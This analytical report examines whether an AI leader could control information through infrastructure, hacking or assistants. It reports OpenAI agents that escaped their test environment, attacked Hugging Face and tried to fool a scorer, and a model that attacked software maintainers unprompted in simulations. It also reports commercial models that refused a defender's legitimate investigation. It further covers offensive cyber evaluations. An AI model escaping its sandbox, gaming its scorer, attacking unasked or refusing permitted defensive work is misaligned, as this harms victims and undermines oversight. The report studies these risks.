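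A cloud company can destroy a customer's records. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, along with the duplicate in a second location. UniSuper recovered because it had backups with another company. Cloud companies can also refuse service. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some storage and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper said the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. A small publisher with one cloud account and no backup would be much easier to silence.

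An accident at Amazon gives some idea of how many organisations depend on one supplier. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes in its northern Virginia data centres clashed, leaving a blank entry in the directory that tells programs where to find a database. The disruption lasted about fifteen hours and affected Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, several British banks and the UK tax authority. Ookla, a company that tracks outages, counted more than 17 million reports from users in over 60 countries. The stored files survived. Customers will wait out a fifteen-hour fault, but those with backups would move to another supplier if an owner shut them out for months. The outage is therefore better evidence of the damage an owner could do in a day than of lasting control.

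### Cables, satellites and the last step to the reader

Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that passes between continents. TeleGeography, a firm that maps them, counts about 600 systems. Google and Meta used to share cables with telephone companies and now also build their own. In February 2025 Meta announced a 50,000-kilometre cable that would connect five continents.

An owner can stop the traffic in its own cable, but on a busy route the traffic will move to other cables. When several cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic, and customers stayed connected at slower speeds. An owner could cut off Europe only if it owned most of the cables that land there. Some islands are far more exposed. Tonga had very limited internet access for about five weeks after a volcanic eruption broke its only international cable in January 2022.

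Satellites provide the best-documented case of one owner deciding who may communicate. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, after Russia's invasion in 2022. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea to stop a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals had lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk has also extended coverage. In June 2025 he announced that Starlink was working in Iran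 during a government internet shutdown.

Starlink's owner had close to decisive control over transmission for the soldiers in the affected area, who had few substitutes and no time to appeal to a court. But those soldiers made up a tiny share of any population, and the great majority of people who read the news use cables and mobile networks that SpaceX doesn't own.

A content-delivery network can block a page. It also usually has to decrypt pages to deliver them quickly and filter out attacks, so it could read or alter them on their way to the reader. Cloudflare, which runs one of these networks, has wide discretion over which customers it serves. In 2017 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, dropped the neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer and told his staff that he had done it because he woke up in a bad mood. The site found other suppliers, though with difficulty. AI companies depend on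 these networks too. On 18 November 2025 an oversized file crashed part of Cloudflare's software, and for several hours many people could not reach ChatGPT.

Apple and Google supply the operating systems on almost every phone, and can change them with an update. They also run the main app stores. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department asked it to. Outside a few jurisdictions, such as the European Union, iPhone owners have no other app store. But anyone can still publish the same reports on a website, which iPhone owners can open in a browser. An operating system that also blocked websites would be far more dangerous, and only Apple and Google could introduce one on most of the world's phones.

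### The best models run on other people's machines

In the capability rankings for June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were level at the top, with Google some way behind. In infrastructure the order is almost the reverse. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone held about a quarter, three-quarters of it on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

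OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists OpenAI's main suppliers as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's as Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent. These estimates are tentative, partly because nobody knows how long chips sit in warehouses before they are installed.

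Google comes closest to owning the whole chain. It designs chips, builds data centres, rents out cloud storage, lays cables, controls Android and its app store, and runs the world's most popular search engine. If it decided to suppress the river story, it could act at several of these points. But it has 16 per cent of the cloud market and doesn't control other companies' servers or Apple's phones, so the newspaper could keep its file with Amazon. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google has also started to put its chips in other companies' data centres, including through deals with Oracle and Crux AI. This widens its market but gives it less control over how those chips are used.

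SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in 2026, owns satellites, huge data centres, the social network X and the AI assistant Grok. But its models trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it rents an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Epoch AI puts the rent for that site and part of another at up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX evidently valued this income more than the chance to hold back a rival by denying it infrastructure.

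So far, a lead in AI has not brought ownership of infrastructure. If anything, dependence on cloud providers weakens the leader. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building competing models and could restrict its access to computing power or raise the price, according to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?*. A cloud provider that wanted to stop a dangerous customer could do so more quickly than most regulators, unless it was also the customer's partner.

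The balance may shift. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. In what it presents as a naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than everyone else. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. These shares refer to the computing power the companies use, not what they own.

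Holding 80 per cent of AI chips would not give the two companies control of archives. They could leave rival developers short of computing power, which would greatly affect the supply of competing assistants, but the newspaper's report would still be stored where it was before.

### Whether a clever machine needs to own anything

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, treats the idea of an all-capable AI as an illusion that distorts policy. His institute, the Internet Governance Project (2024), summarised an earlier version of the argument, in which he also rejects the assumption that superior powers of calculation would give an AI unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

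The objection is clearly strong when applied to infrastructure. However capable an AI is, someone still has to make an undersea cable, hire one of the few dozen ships able to lay it and get permission to bring it ashore. Data centres are no easier to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that an empty plot of land is no replacement for a site that already has permits and a large grid connection.

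But Mueller is criticising the idea of a machine whose intelligence makes it all-powerful. An AI leader is a company or a state with money and lawyers, and it can buy physical things as other organisations do, without using force. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annual revenue was running at less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of loans connected with the programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Other lenders put about $15.2 billion into five data centres, which the company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic.

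Under these contracts, Anthropic gets the computing power without owning the chips or the buildings, and two of its suppliers have a say in what happens if it falls behind on its rent. The chip maker Broadcom backs most of the first loan, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange the sale of the machines. Google supports the data centre loans, and at one site it can take over Fluidstack's lease.

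Anthropic now plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and to set up its own data centres, according to the filing for its initial public offering (IPO), as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Other estimates of the commitments differ because they count different contracts and the company redacted the total. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (International Business Times UK, 2026) cites figures of at least $518 billion from Reuters and up to $807 billion from MarketWatch.

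### What AI money could buy

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. That would buy many transatlantic cables, at a few hundred million dollars each, but not Amazon's cloud business, whose revenue is running at $184 billion a year. The companies that own the infrastructure holding the most records are richer than the AI developers and have no reason to sell.

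Most of the money is also already committed. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is more than twice its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and about one and a half times its annualized revenue in the third. Meanwhile, Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave whenever they like. A company in this position has to keep selling good answers to keep its customers, which limits how much it can spend on owning the world's networks for the sake of control.

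An AI leader could afford to buy some of the smaller layers of this infrastructure, and one is already being sold. Hugging Face runs the best-known website for publishing open-weight models and the data used to train them. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had enough cash on hand to pay that price ten times over. Buying the company also gives far more lasting access to its systems than breaking into them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

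An owner of Hugging Face could take down a model, slow a competitor's downloads or look at files customers had marked private. Taking models down would weaken one check on the leading assistants. But the owner couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded, and other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, host many of the same models. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep its promise, since everyone who runs an open model needs chips. That reason would weaken if Nvidia earned more from its own models than from selling chips to run other people's.

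The purchase is good evidence that a rich company can acquire part of the information infrastructure without coercing anyone. It is weaker evidence about AI leaders, because Nvidia's money comes from selling chips to all of them. If AI revenue disappoints, infrastructure owners could buy AI companies instead. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that after a crash like those of the railway age, dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals. The companies that now rent data centers to AI developers might then own the best models too. That would end the separation between model developers and infrastructure owners, which is now one of the better safeguards.

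An owner can gain power without buying anything if others come to depend on what it owns. Ukraine's army chose Starlink because it worked, and banks chose Amazon because it was cheaper than running their own machines. An AI leader could gain the same kind of power if hospitals, newspapers and ministries kept their files in its products. But Mueller's point about social institutions still applies, because a company owns a data centre under the law of the country where it stands, and contracts and property deeds are worth only what courts will enforce.

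### Borders in the infrastructure

A country's law can also reach data stored outside its borders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data that it controls, even if the server is abroad. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. American sanctions can also disrupt services abroad. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after Washington sanctioned him. Microsoft denied having cut off the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

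Many governments have responded with data-localisation rules, which require companies to keep certain records inside the country. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015. Since 2018, Apple has stored the iCloud files of its customers in China with a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. The European Union relies more on setting conditions for sending personal data abroad.

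Such rules make it harder for a foreign AI leader to gather the world's records in one place, or to remove them all with one decision. They do much less to protect people from their own government, because they put the servers within reach of its police. They can also make records easier to lose. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

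National borders therefore matter more to this route than which company has the best model. American companies with at least 2 per cent of the cloud market together took 74 per cent of the world's cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026, based on the shares Haranas gives. Nvidia, Cloudflare, SpaceX, Apple and Google are American too. If the United States government were the AI leader, it could give many of these companies orders without buying them, within the limits set by its courts and voters. It would have much less power in China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power in leading AI chips, which is a serious handicap in training the best models but more than enough to store and deliver the news.

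## Could an AI leader break into, alter or erase information that others hold?

An AI leader could break into archives it doesn't own. Of the three routes to control, this one depends most directly on having better AI. Models improve fastest at skills that are easy to check, and hacking is one of them. An intruder can also ignore the limits that property law and borders place on a lawful owner of data centres, so a company could reach its rivals' servers and a state could reach servers abroad.

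### Reading, altering and destroying

How much control a break-in gives the leader depends on what it does once inside. To find out who the reporter's source on the poisoned river was, the leader has to break into only one place that holds her private notes. Reading everybody's notes is much harder, because the leader would have to break into thousands of organisations with different equipment and keep its access while they replace machines and change passwords. Reading can also show the leader who its opponents are and where they keep their copies, but it doesn't alter or remove any records, so the public can still find whatever it could find before.

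The intruder might alter the published report so that later readers think the factory was never at fault. A change on the newspaper's server might go unnoticed for months. But copies elsewhere would still have the original text, and anyone who compared one with the altered version would see the difference. To succeed everywhere, the intruder would have to change every copy in the same way before anyone compared them.

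Owners usually notice a missing file sooner than a changed one, and can restore it from a backup. To erase information completely, an intruder has to find every copy and delete them all quickly, because other holders can disconnect their machines once they learn of the first losses. But it has to delete each copy only once, and the loss is permanent if it gets them all, so a lead of a few months might be enough. Keeping a false version in place for years would take continuing access to everyone's systems.

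### What the tests of 2026 show

The most informative public tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines advanced models, often before their release. AISI builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

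These networks were easy targets. AISI gave the models initial access, nobody was defending the machines, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that a successful run had a median cost of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

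The price of a break-in strongly affects whether an AI leader could attack networks everywhere. Skilled human intruders are scarce, and breaking into a thousand networks would keep a large team of them busy for years. If a thousand organisations had defences like Zero Energy's, breaking into all of them would cost about $168,000 at the newer Astra's median price. The quality of the defences, rather than money or staff, would then be the only limit on the scale of an attack.

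But Zero Energy's defences were incomplete. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* notes that it had no real users, no cloud systems and no team watching for intruders. Because of a setup error, the models also started further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login details. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Those less secure networks probably include the ones at local newspapers and university libraries.

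AISI also ran the test with the models' safeguards against misuse switched off. This is an important limitation when judging what ordinary criminals could do, but it is much less important here, because an AI leader can switch off the safeguards on its own model. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

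OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, Critical, before releasing it in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can earn this rating by finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

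A flaw in a browser or an operating system is more dangerous than a weakness in one company's network, because millions of machines run the same software. Still, OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" systems, and an intruder who wants to erase a record must get into every system that holds it. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a very large gain in a single generation, but the model failed to solve the other 140.

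### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the website for sharing open models, had to deal with intruders of this kind. OpenAI was testing agents on security problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how the agents got out of their test environment and attacked the site. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and some 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Nobody had told them to attack, and most were apparently trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

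The agents read some of Hugging Face's internal data and collected login credentials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the only customer files they opened were five datasets of solutions to security challenges. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they also gained administrator control over parts of the internal systems and could have changed private source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence that they had tampered with any public model or dataset.

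So the case is good evidence that AI agents can read information that others hold, and fairly good evidence that they can get the access they would need to alter it. It is poor evidence about whether they could destroy it. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If the agents had tried, they might have deleted a great many files from the site, but they would have missed every copy that users had already downloaded and anything the company kept on disconnected disks.

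Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. A leader trying to rewrite the world's archives in secret would need every victim to be less observant than Hugging Face was. But the agents spread through several internal systems over a single weekend, and an attacker who wanted to destroy data would not have needed much longer.

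### Defenders can use the same models

Hugging Face found the intruders partly by using its own AI to sort through security alerts and link the ones that mattered. It then used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the days it would normally take.

But the first models Hugging Face tried, which were commercial ones it reached over the internet, refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. That model was months behind the leading ones but good enough to analyse the attack. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders better access. However, OpenAI decides whom to trust, and an AI leader seeking control would be unlikely to admit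 the archives it meant to attack.

AI can also help before an attack by finding flaws for defenders to repair. In April Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. Anthropic gave selected partners early access, under the name Project Glasswing, to get such flaws fixed, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for errors in a test version of its own research platform, and repaired several real ones. Each repair protects against every intruder who might have used that flaw, however capable the intruder's AI. If defenders repaired most of the flaws first, a later lead in AI would help an intruder much less.

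A model may find a flaw in hours, but repairs spread slowly because they have to reach every machine that runs the software, including old ones that nobody maintains. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among defenders' handicaps. A hospital can't install an update that might crash its equipment, while an attacker whose program crashes can try again. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, and to take offline any old system that they can't repair or monitor. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, though it also notes long-term potential for defence. The near-term forecast seems right for small archives with no security staff.

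How long the advantage would last depends on how soon others get similar tools. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. AISI has since found a narrower gap, though it could not say whether open models would match the most recent jumps. AISI thinks models with abilities like Astra's may appear with open weights in 2027. A leader might therefore have several months, perhaps a year, to break into systems that others did not yet know how to defend. That could be enough time to destroy information in a short burst, but it is too little to keep forging it undetected for years.

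### Why independence matters more than the number of copies

Whether a record would survive such a burst depends partly on how many copies exist. Suppose the leader has a 0.9 probability of destroying any one copy, and that success against one does not affect the chance of success against another. The probability of destroying all *n* copies is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 for 10 copies and 0.005 for 50.

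In practice the attempts won't be independent. The fifty copies may sit on machines that run the same operating system, belong to the same cloud company, or use the same administrator's password. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that one shared flaw lets the leader destroy every copy at once. The probability of total loss is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.9ⁿ).

| Number of copies | Probability of losing all, if independent | Probability of losing all, with a 0.2 chance of a shared flaw |
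|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| 200 | almost 0 | 0.20 |

With fifty copies, the shared flaw makes total loss about forty times as likely. Adding more copies of the same sort doesn't help, because the risk never falls below 0.20. The shared flaw can't reach a disconnected disk, so if the leader has an even chance of destroying the disk by other means, such as burglary, adding a single copy there halves the risk to 0.10. Beyond the first few dozen copies, then, adding an independent copy reduces the risk far more than adding more of the same sort.

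Something very similar happened to the shipping company Maersk in June 2017. Malicious software called NotPetya spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and wiped computers around the world. Maersk had about 150 servers that each held a copy of its network directory and served as a backup for the others. Andy Greenberg later reported in *Wired* that the attack wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected beforehand. The company rebuilt its network from that copy.

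Shared software is therefore an obvious target for anyone who wants to reach many copies at once. Much of the world's software relies on components that small groups of volunteers maintain. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation by AISI in which Astra tried to attack such volunteers. The Next Web reported that an early version of Astra, with some safeguards off, carried out such an attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, although nobody had asked it to. Volunteers who spot a tampered component can warn its users, but one successful attack on a popular component would make the 0.2 in the calculation look optimistic.

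The other invented number, the leader's 0.9 chance of destroying each copy, matters just as much. If that chance were 0.99, the leader would have a 0.61 probability of destroying all fifty independent copies, and the holders would need about 300 copies to bring the risk down to 5 per cent. AISI's results don't show which figure is nearer the truth. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, and at that rate the leader would almost certainly fail to destroy all fifty copies on similar but independent networks. All twelve runs also attacked the same network, so they reveal little about how much defences vary between organisations.

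### Encryption, offline backups and hashes

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Computing power is of little use for guessing the key. A common key length, 128 bits, allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Intruders instead steal the key or wait until the owner opens the file. A lead in mathematics might matter more than a lead in computing power. Most of the world relies on a handful of encryption methods, so if an AI found a weakness in one of them, a huge number of systems would share it. There is no public sign of such a discovery.

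Encryption doesn't prevent destruction, because an intruder can delete a file it can't read. The best protection is an offline backup, such as a tape in a vault, which an intruder can't reach over a network. But offline backups are always somewhat out of date, someone has to connect them to restore the files, and a backup made after an undetected forgery will preserve the forgery. Restoring the files also requires working machines. When criminals broke into the British Library's systems in October 2023, they copied about 600 gigabytes of data and destroyed servers to hinder the library's recovery. The library reported afterwards that it had safe copies of all its digital collections, but nowhere suitable to restore them.

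An archive can detect alteration with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. If someone changes one word of the river story, the program produces a completely different code, and nobody knows how to write a second text that gives the same code under a modern method. But an intruder who can change the story may be able to change the stored hash too. The newspaper can guard against this by publishing the hash on the day the story appears, somewhere that many people keep copies. The company Surety began printing such codes in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times* in 1995, and some services now record them in Bitcoin's public ledger. To backdate a forgery, the intruder would have to change every copy of that day's newspaper or the whole ledger.

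A trustworthy public hash also makes forgery much harder, because readers can use it to prove which version of the story is the original as long as one intact copy survives. An intruder therefore has to reach every copy, just as they would to erase the story. Without a hash, readers who find two versions can only judge by which is more common, so an intruder might succeed by altering most of the copies.

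These measures help only if somebody makes the comparison. Few readers will check a hash, though a handful of journalists and librarians may be enough to raise the alarm. A hash also cannot restore a lost text or show that the story was true when the newspaper printed it.

### Archives are few, and records vanish anyway

The arithmetic holds only if somebody made the copies. For most of the web, the main copy outside the publisher's servers is in the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco. Disrupting web archives has not required anything like the AI of 2026. In October 2024 attackers stole the details of 31 million Internet Archive user accounts, defaced its website and flooded it with traffic. The archived pages survived, but the Wayback Machine was unavailable for several days, and for a time after it returned people could look up old pages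 but not save new ones. Libraries in several countries also collect web pages, but the attack on the British Library had already taken the UK Web Archive offline, and it stayed offline for more than a year.

Publishers are now reducing the number of copies of their own articles. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reported that *The New York Times* was blocking the crawler that the Internet Archive uses to collect pages, and that *The Guardian* had limited the archive's access. Both reasonably feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive without paying. Nieman Lab found 241 news sites in nine countries that blocked at least one of the archive's crawlers. As a result, some articles may exist only on the publisher's servers and backups. For those articles *n* may be as low as two or three, and one administrator may control all the copies.

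Many records disappear without any attack. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer available ten years later. Owners stop paying for websites, redesign them or go out of business. An AI leader that wanted the river story gone might only have to wait until the newspaper closed. But this loss is haphazard and tends to spare whatever people care enough to copy. People will probably make more copies of a famous document if they see someone trying to suppress it, while a local planning record that nobody has read for years may vanish unnoticed. An intruder would have its best chance with obscure records whose importance only becomes clear later.

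### Error correction for rulers and dissidents

Digital copies can also last far longer than any website. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) conclude that an institution run by advanced AI could probably keep its goals unchanged for millions of years if it had overwhelming power. Part of their reasoning concerns the storage of information.

Small random errors are easy to correct. Suppose a computer stores each digit three times and reads whichever value appears most often. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, or about 0.001 per cent with five copies. In theory, more efficient methods can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes for long enough messages, while multiplying the storage by only a modest constant.

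All these methods assume that errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages every digit at once, so that no code inside that computer can save the information. They propose keeping copies in many distant places and replacing each one as soon as it is damaged or lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all. Replacing copies helps considerably, and the calculation with fifty copies leaves it out. Libraries in the LOCKSS system ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), which began at Stanford University, regularly compare their copies of journals and repair any that differ, so an intruder has to damage the copies faster than the libraries repair them.

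Finnveden and colleagues discuss a ruling institution that wants to preserve its values, but by the same mathematics, redundancy would preserve its opponents' records for centuries too. A dissident can put the river story, a hundred other reports and their hashes on a cheap memory stick and give copies to friends in ten countries. Because only one copy has to survive, the technology by itself gives the dissident the advantage.

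The ruler gains the advantage by controlling the hardware. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine has uncontested military and economic dominance, and could assign a loyal AI system to watch every person. A government that powerful could also require every phone and computer to search for forbidden files and delete them, ban the sale of unapproved disks, and send police to look for old ones. Copies on a thousand dissidents' devices would then all be vulnerable in the same way, because the ruler would decide what those devices do. But such a ruler would have gained control through force and manufacturing, and would have little need to break into anything.

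## How much of what people learn already passes through AI assistants?

The owner of a popular assistant can affect how many people hear of the river story without breaking into an archive or changing any copy of it, as long as enough people ask the assistant instead of looking for themselves. So far few people rely on assistants for news, but a great many use them to look up other things.

### From a list of links to one answer

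Suppose a woman who lives near the river wants to know whether it is safe to swim in. A search engine gives her about ten links, each with a title and a line or two of text. The engine has already done much of the selection, because few people look beyond the first results. But she can see that the newspaper, the factory's owner and the local council have all published something, choose which of their pages to open, and notice where they disagree.

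An assistant with access to the web turns her question into one or more searches, picks a few of the results, and writes an answer from passages in them, usually with some links. If it doesn't search, it answers from what it learned in training. Either way, she doesn't see what it left out. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, warn that AI systems may merge searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation into a single interface, which gives people fewer chances to judge how far to trust a claim. Readers used to weigh the council's word against the newspaper's themselves, but much of that judgment now depends on how a company has trained and instructed its model. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that EU law should treat such a service as a search engine, and the European Commission has since designated ChatGPT as one.

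Readers keep some control because they can ask the assistant whether anyone disputes its answer. Those who do may learn more than a hurried reader who opens one link out of ten. But the reply comes from the same system, so asking is a weak check on the company that runs it. The links are a better check if people open them and the linked pages support the answer. In 2025, journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four assistants for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent.

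### News is a small part of what people ask about

The best figures on news come from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, whose *Digital News Report 2026* surveyed about 100,000 people in 48 markets. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news.

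Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through platforms. In the youngest group, 17 per cent use chatbots for news, compared with 5 per cent in the oldest. Use also rises with interest in the news, from 7 per cent among people who get news just once a day to 18 per cent among the most avid consumers. The typical user therefore has plenty of other sources and is probably harder to mislead than the average person. This may change if the habit spreads to people who follow the news less closely.

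Only 20 per cent of respondents trust news from chatbots, while 37 per cent trust most news most of the time. But the share who trust chatbot news is 44 per cent among people who use chatbots, compared with 17 per cent among people who don't. The Reuters Institute finds that trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, probably because people choose to ask a chatbot but often come across news on social media by accident. Low trust therefore slows adoption but does little to protect people who already use chatbots.

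About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. It gives the chatbot's owner some influence over what people think of articles they found elsewhere, and surveys of where people get their news don't measure that influence.

The numbers for all uses are far larger. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI has to publish how many people use ChatGPT's search feature in the European Union. It reported an average of 120.4 million a month in October 2025, and Search Engine Journal gives 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, for the six months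 to September, as 185.6 million. That is 54 per cent more than a year earlier and equal to about 41 per cent of the EU's population, although OpenAI cautions against using the number for anything but legal compliance.

If about two-fifths of Europeans search with ChatGPT, but only a tenth of people worldwide use any chatbot for news, most of the searches must be about something else. An earlier survey of six countries supports this. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 24 per cent of people used AI to look for information each week, four times as many as used it for news. But the two uses overlap, since the woman who asks about swimming may learn that a factory poisoned the river without thinking of this as news.

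### Summaries in search results

People also read AI-written answers without opening an assistant. Google places summaries called AI Overviews above many search results, and in July 2025 it reported that they had more than 2 billion monthly users. In the survey by Simon and colleagues, 54 per cent of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer in search results during the previous week, far more than used any chatbot for news.

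How often the summaries appear is less certain. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found a summary in 18 per cent of their Google searches. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives a US share of 62 per cent by the autumn of 2026, but this figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency whose sample of searches may differ from Pew's. Google turns the summaries off for some queries about breaking news and shows original reporting instead. Someone who searches for the river story on the day it appears will probably get the newspaper's own headline, while a search a month later for the chemical's health effects may bring up a summary.

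Pew also found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when a summary appeared and in 15 per cent when none did. This doesn't prove that summaries halve the number of clicks, because Google may show them more often for simple questions that need no further reading. People clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits where one appeared, which shows that very few check a summary against its sources.

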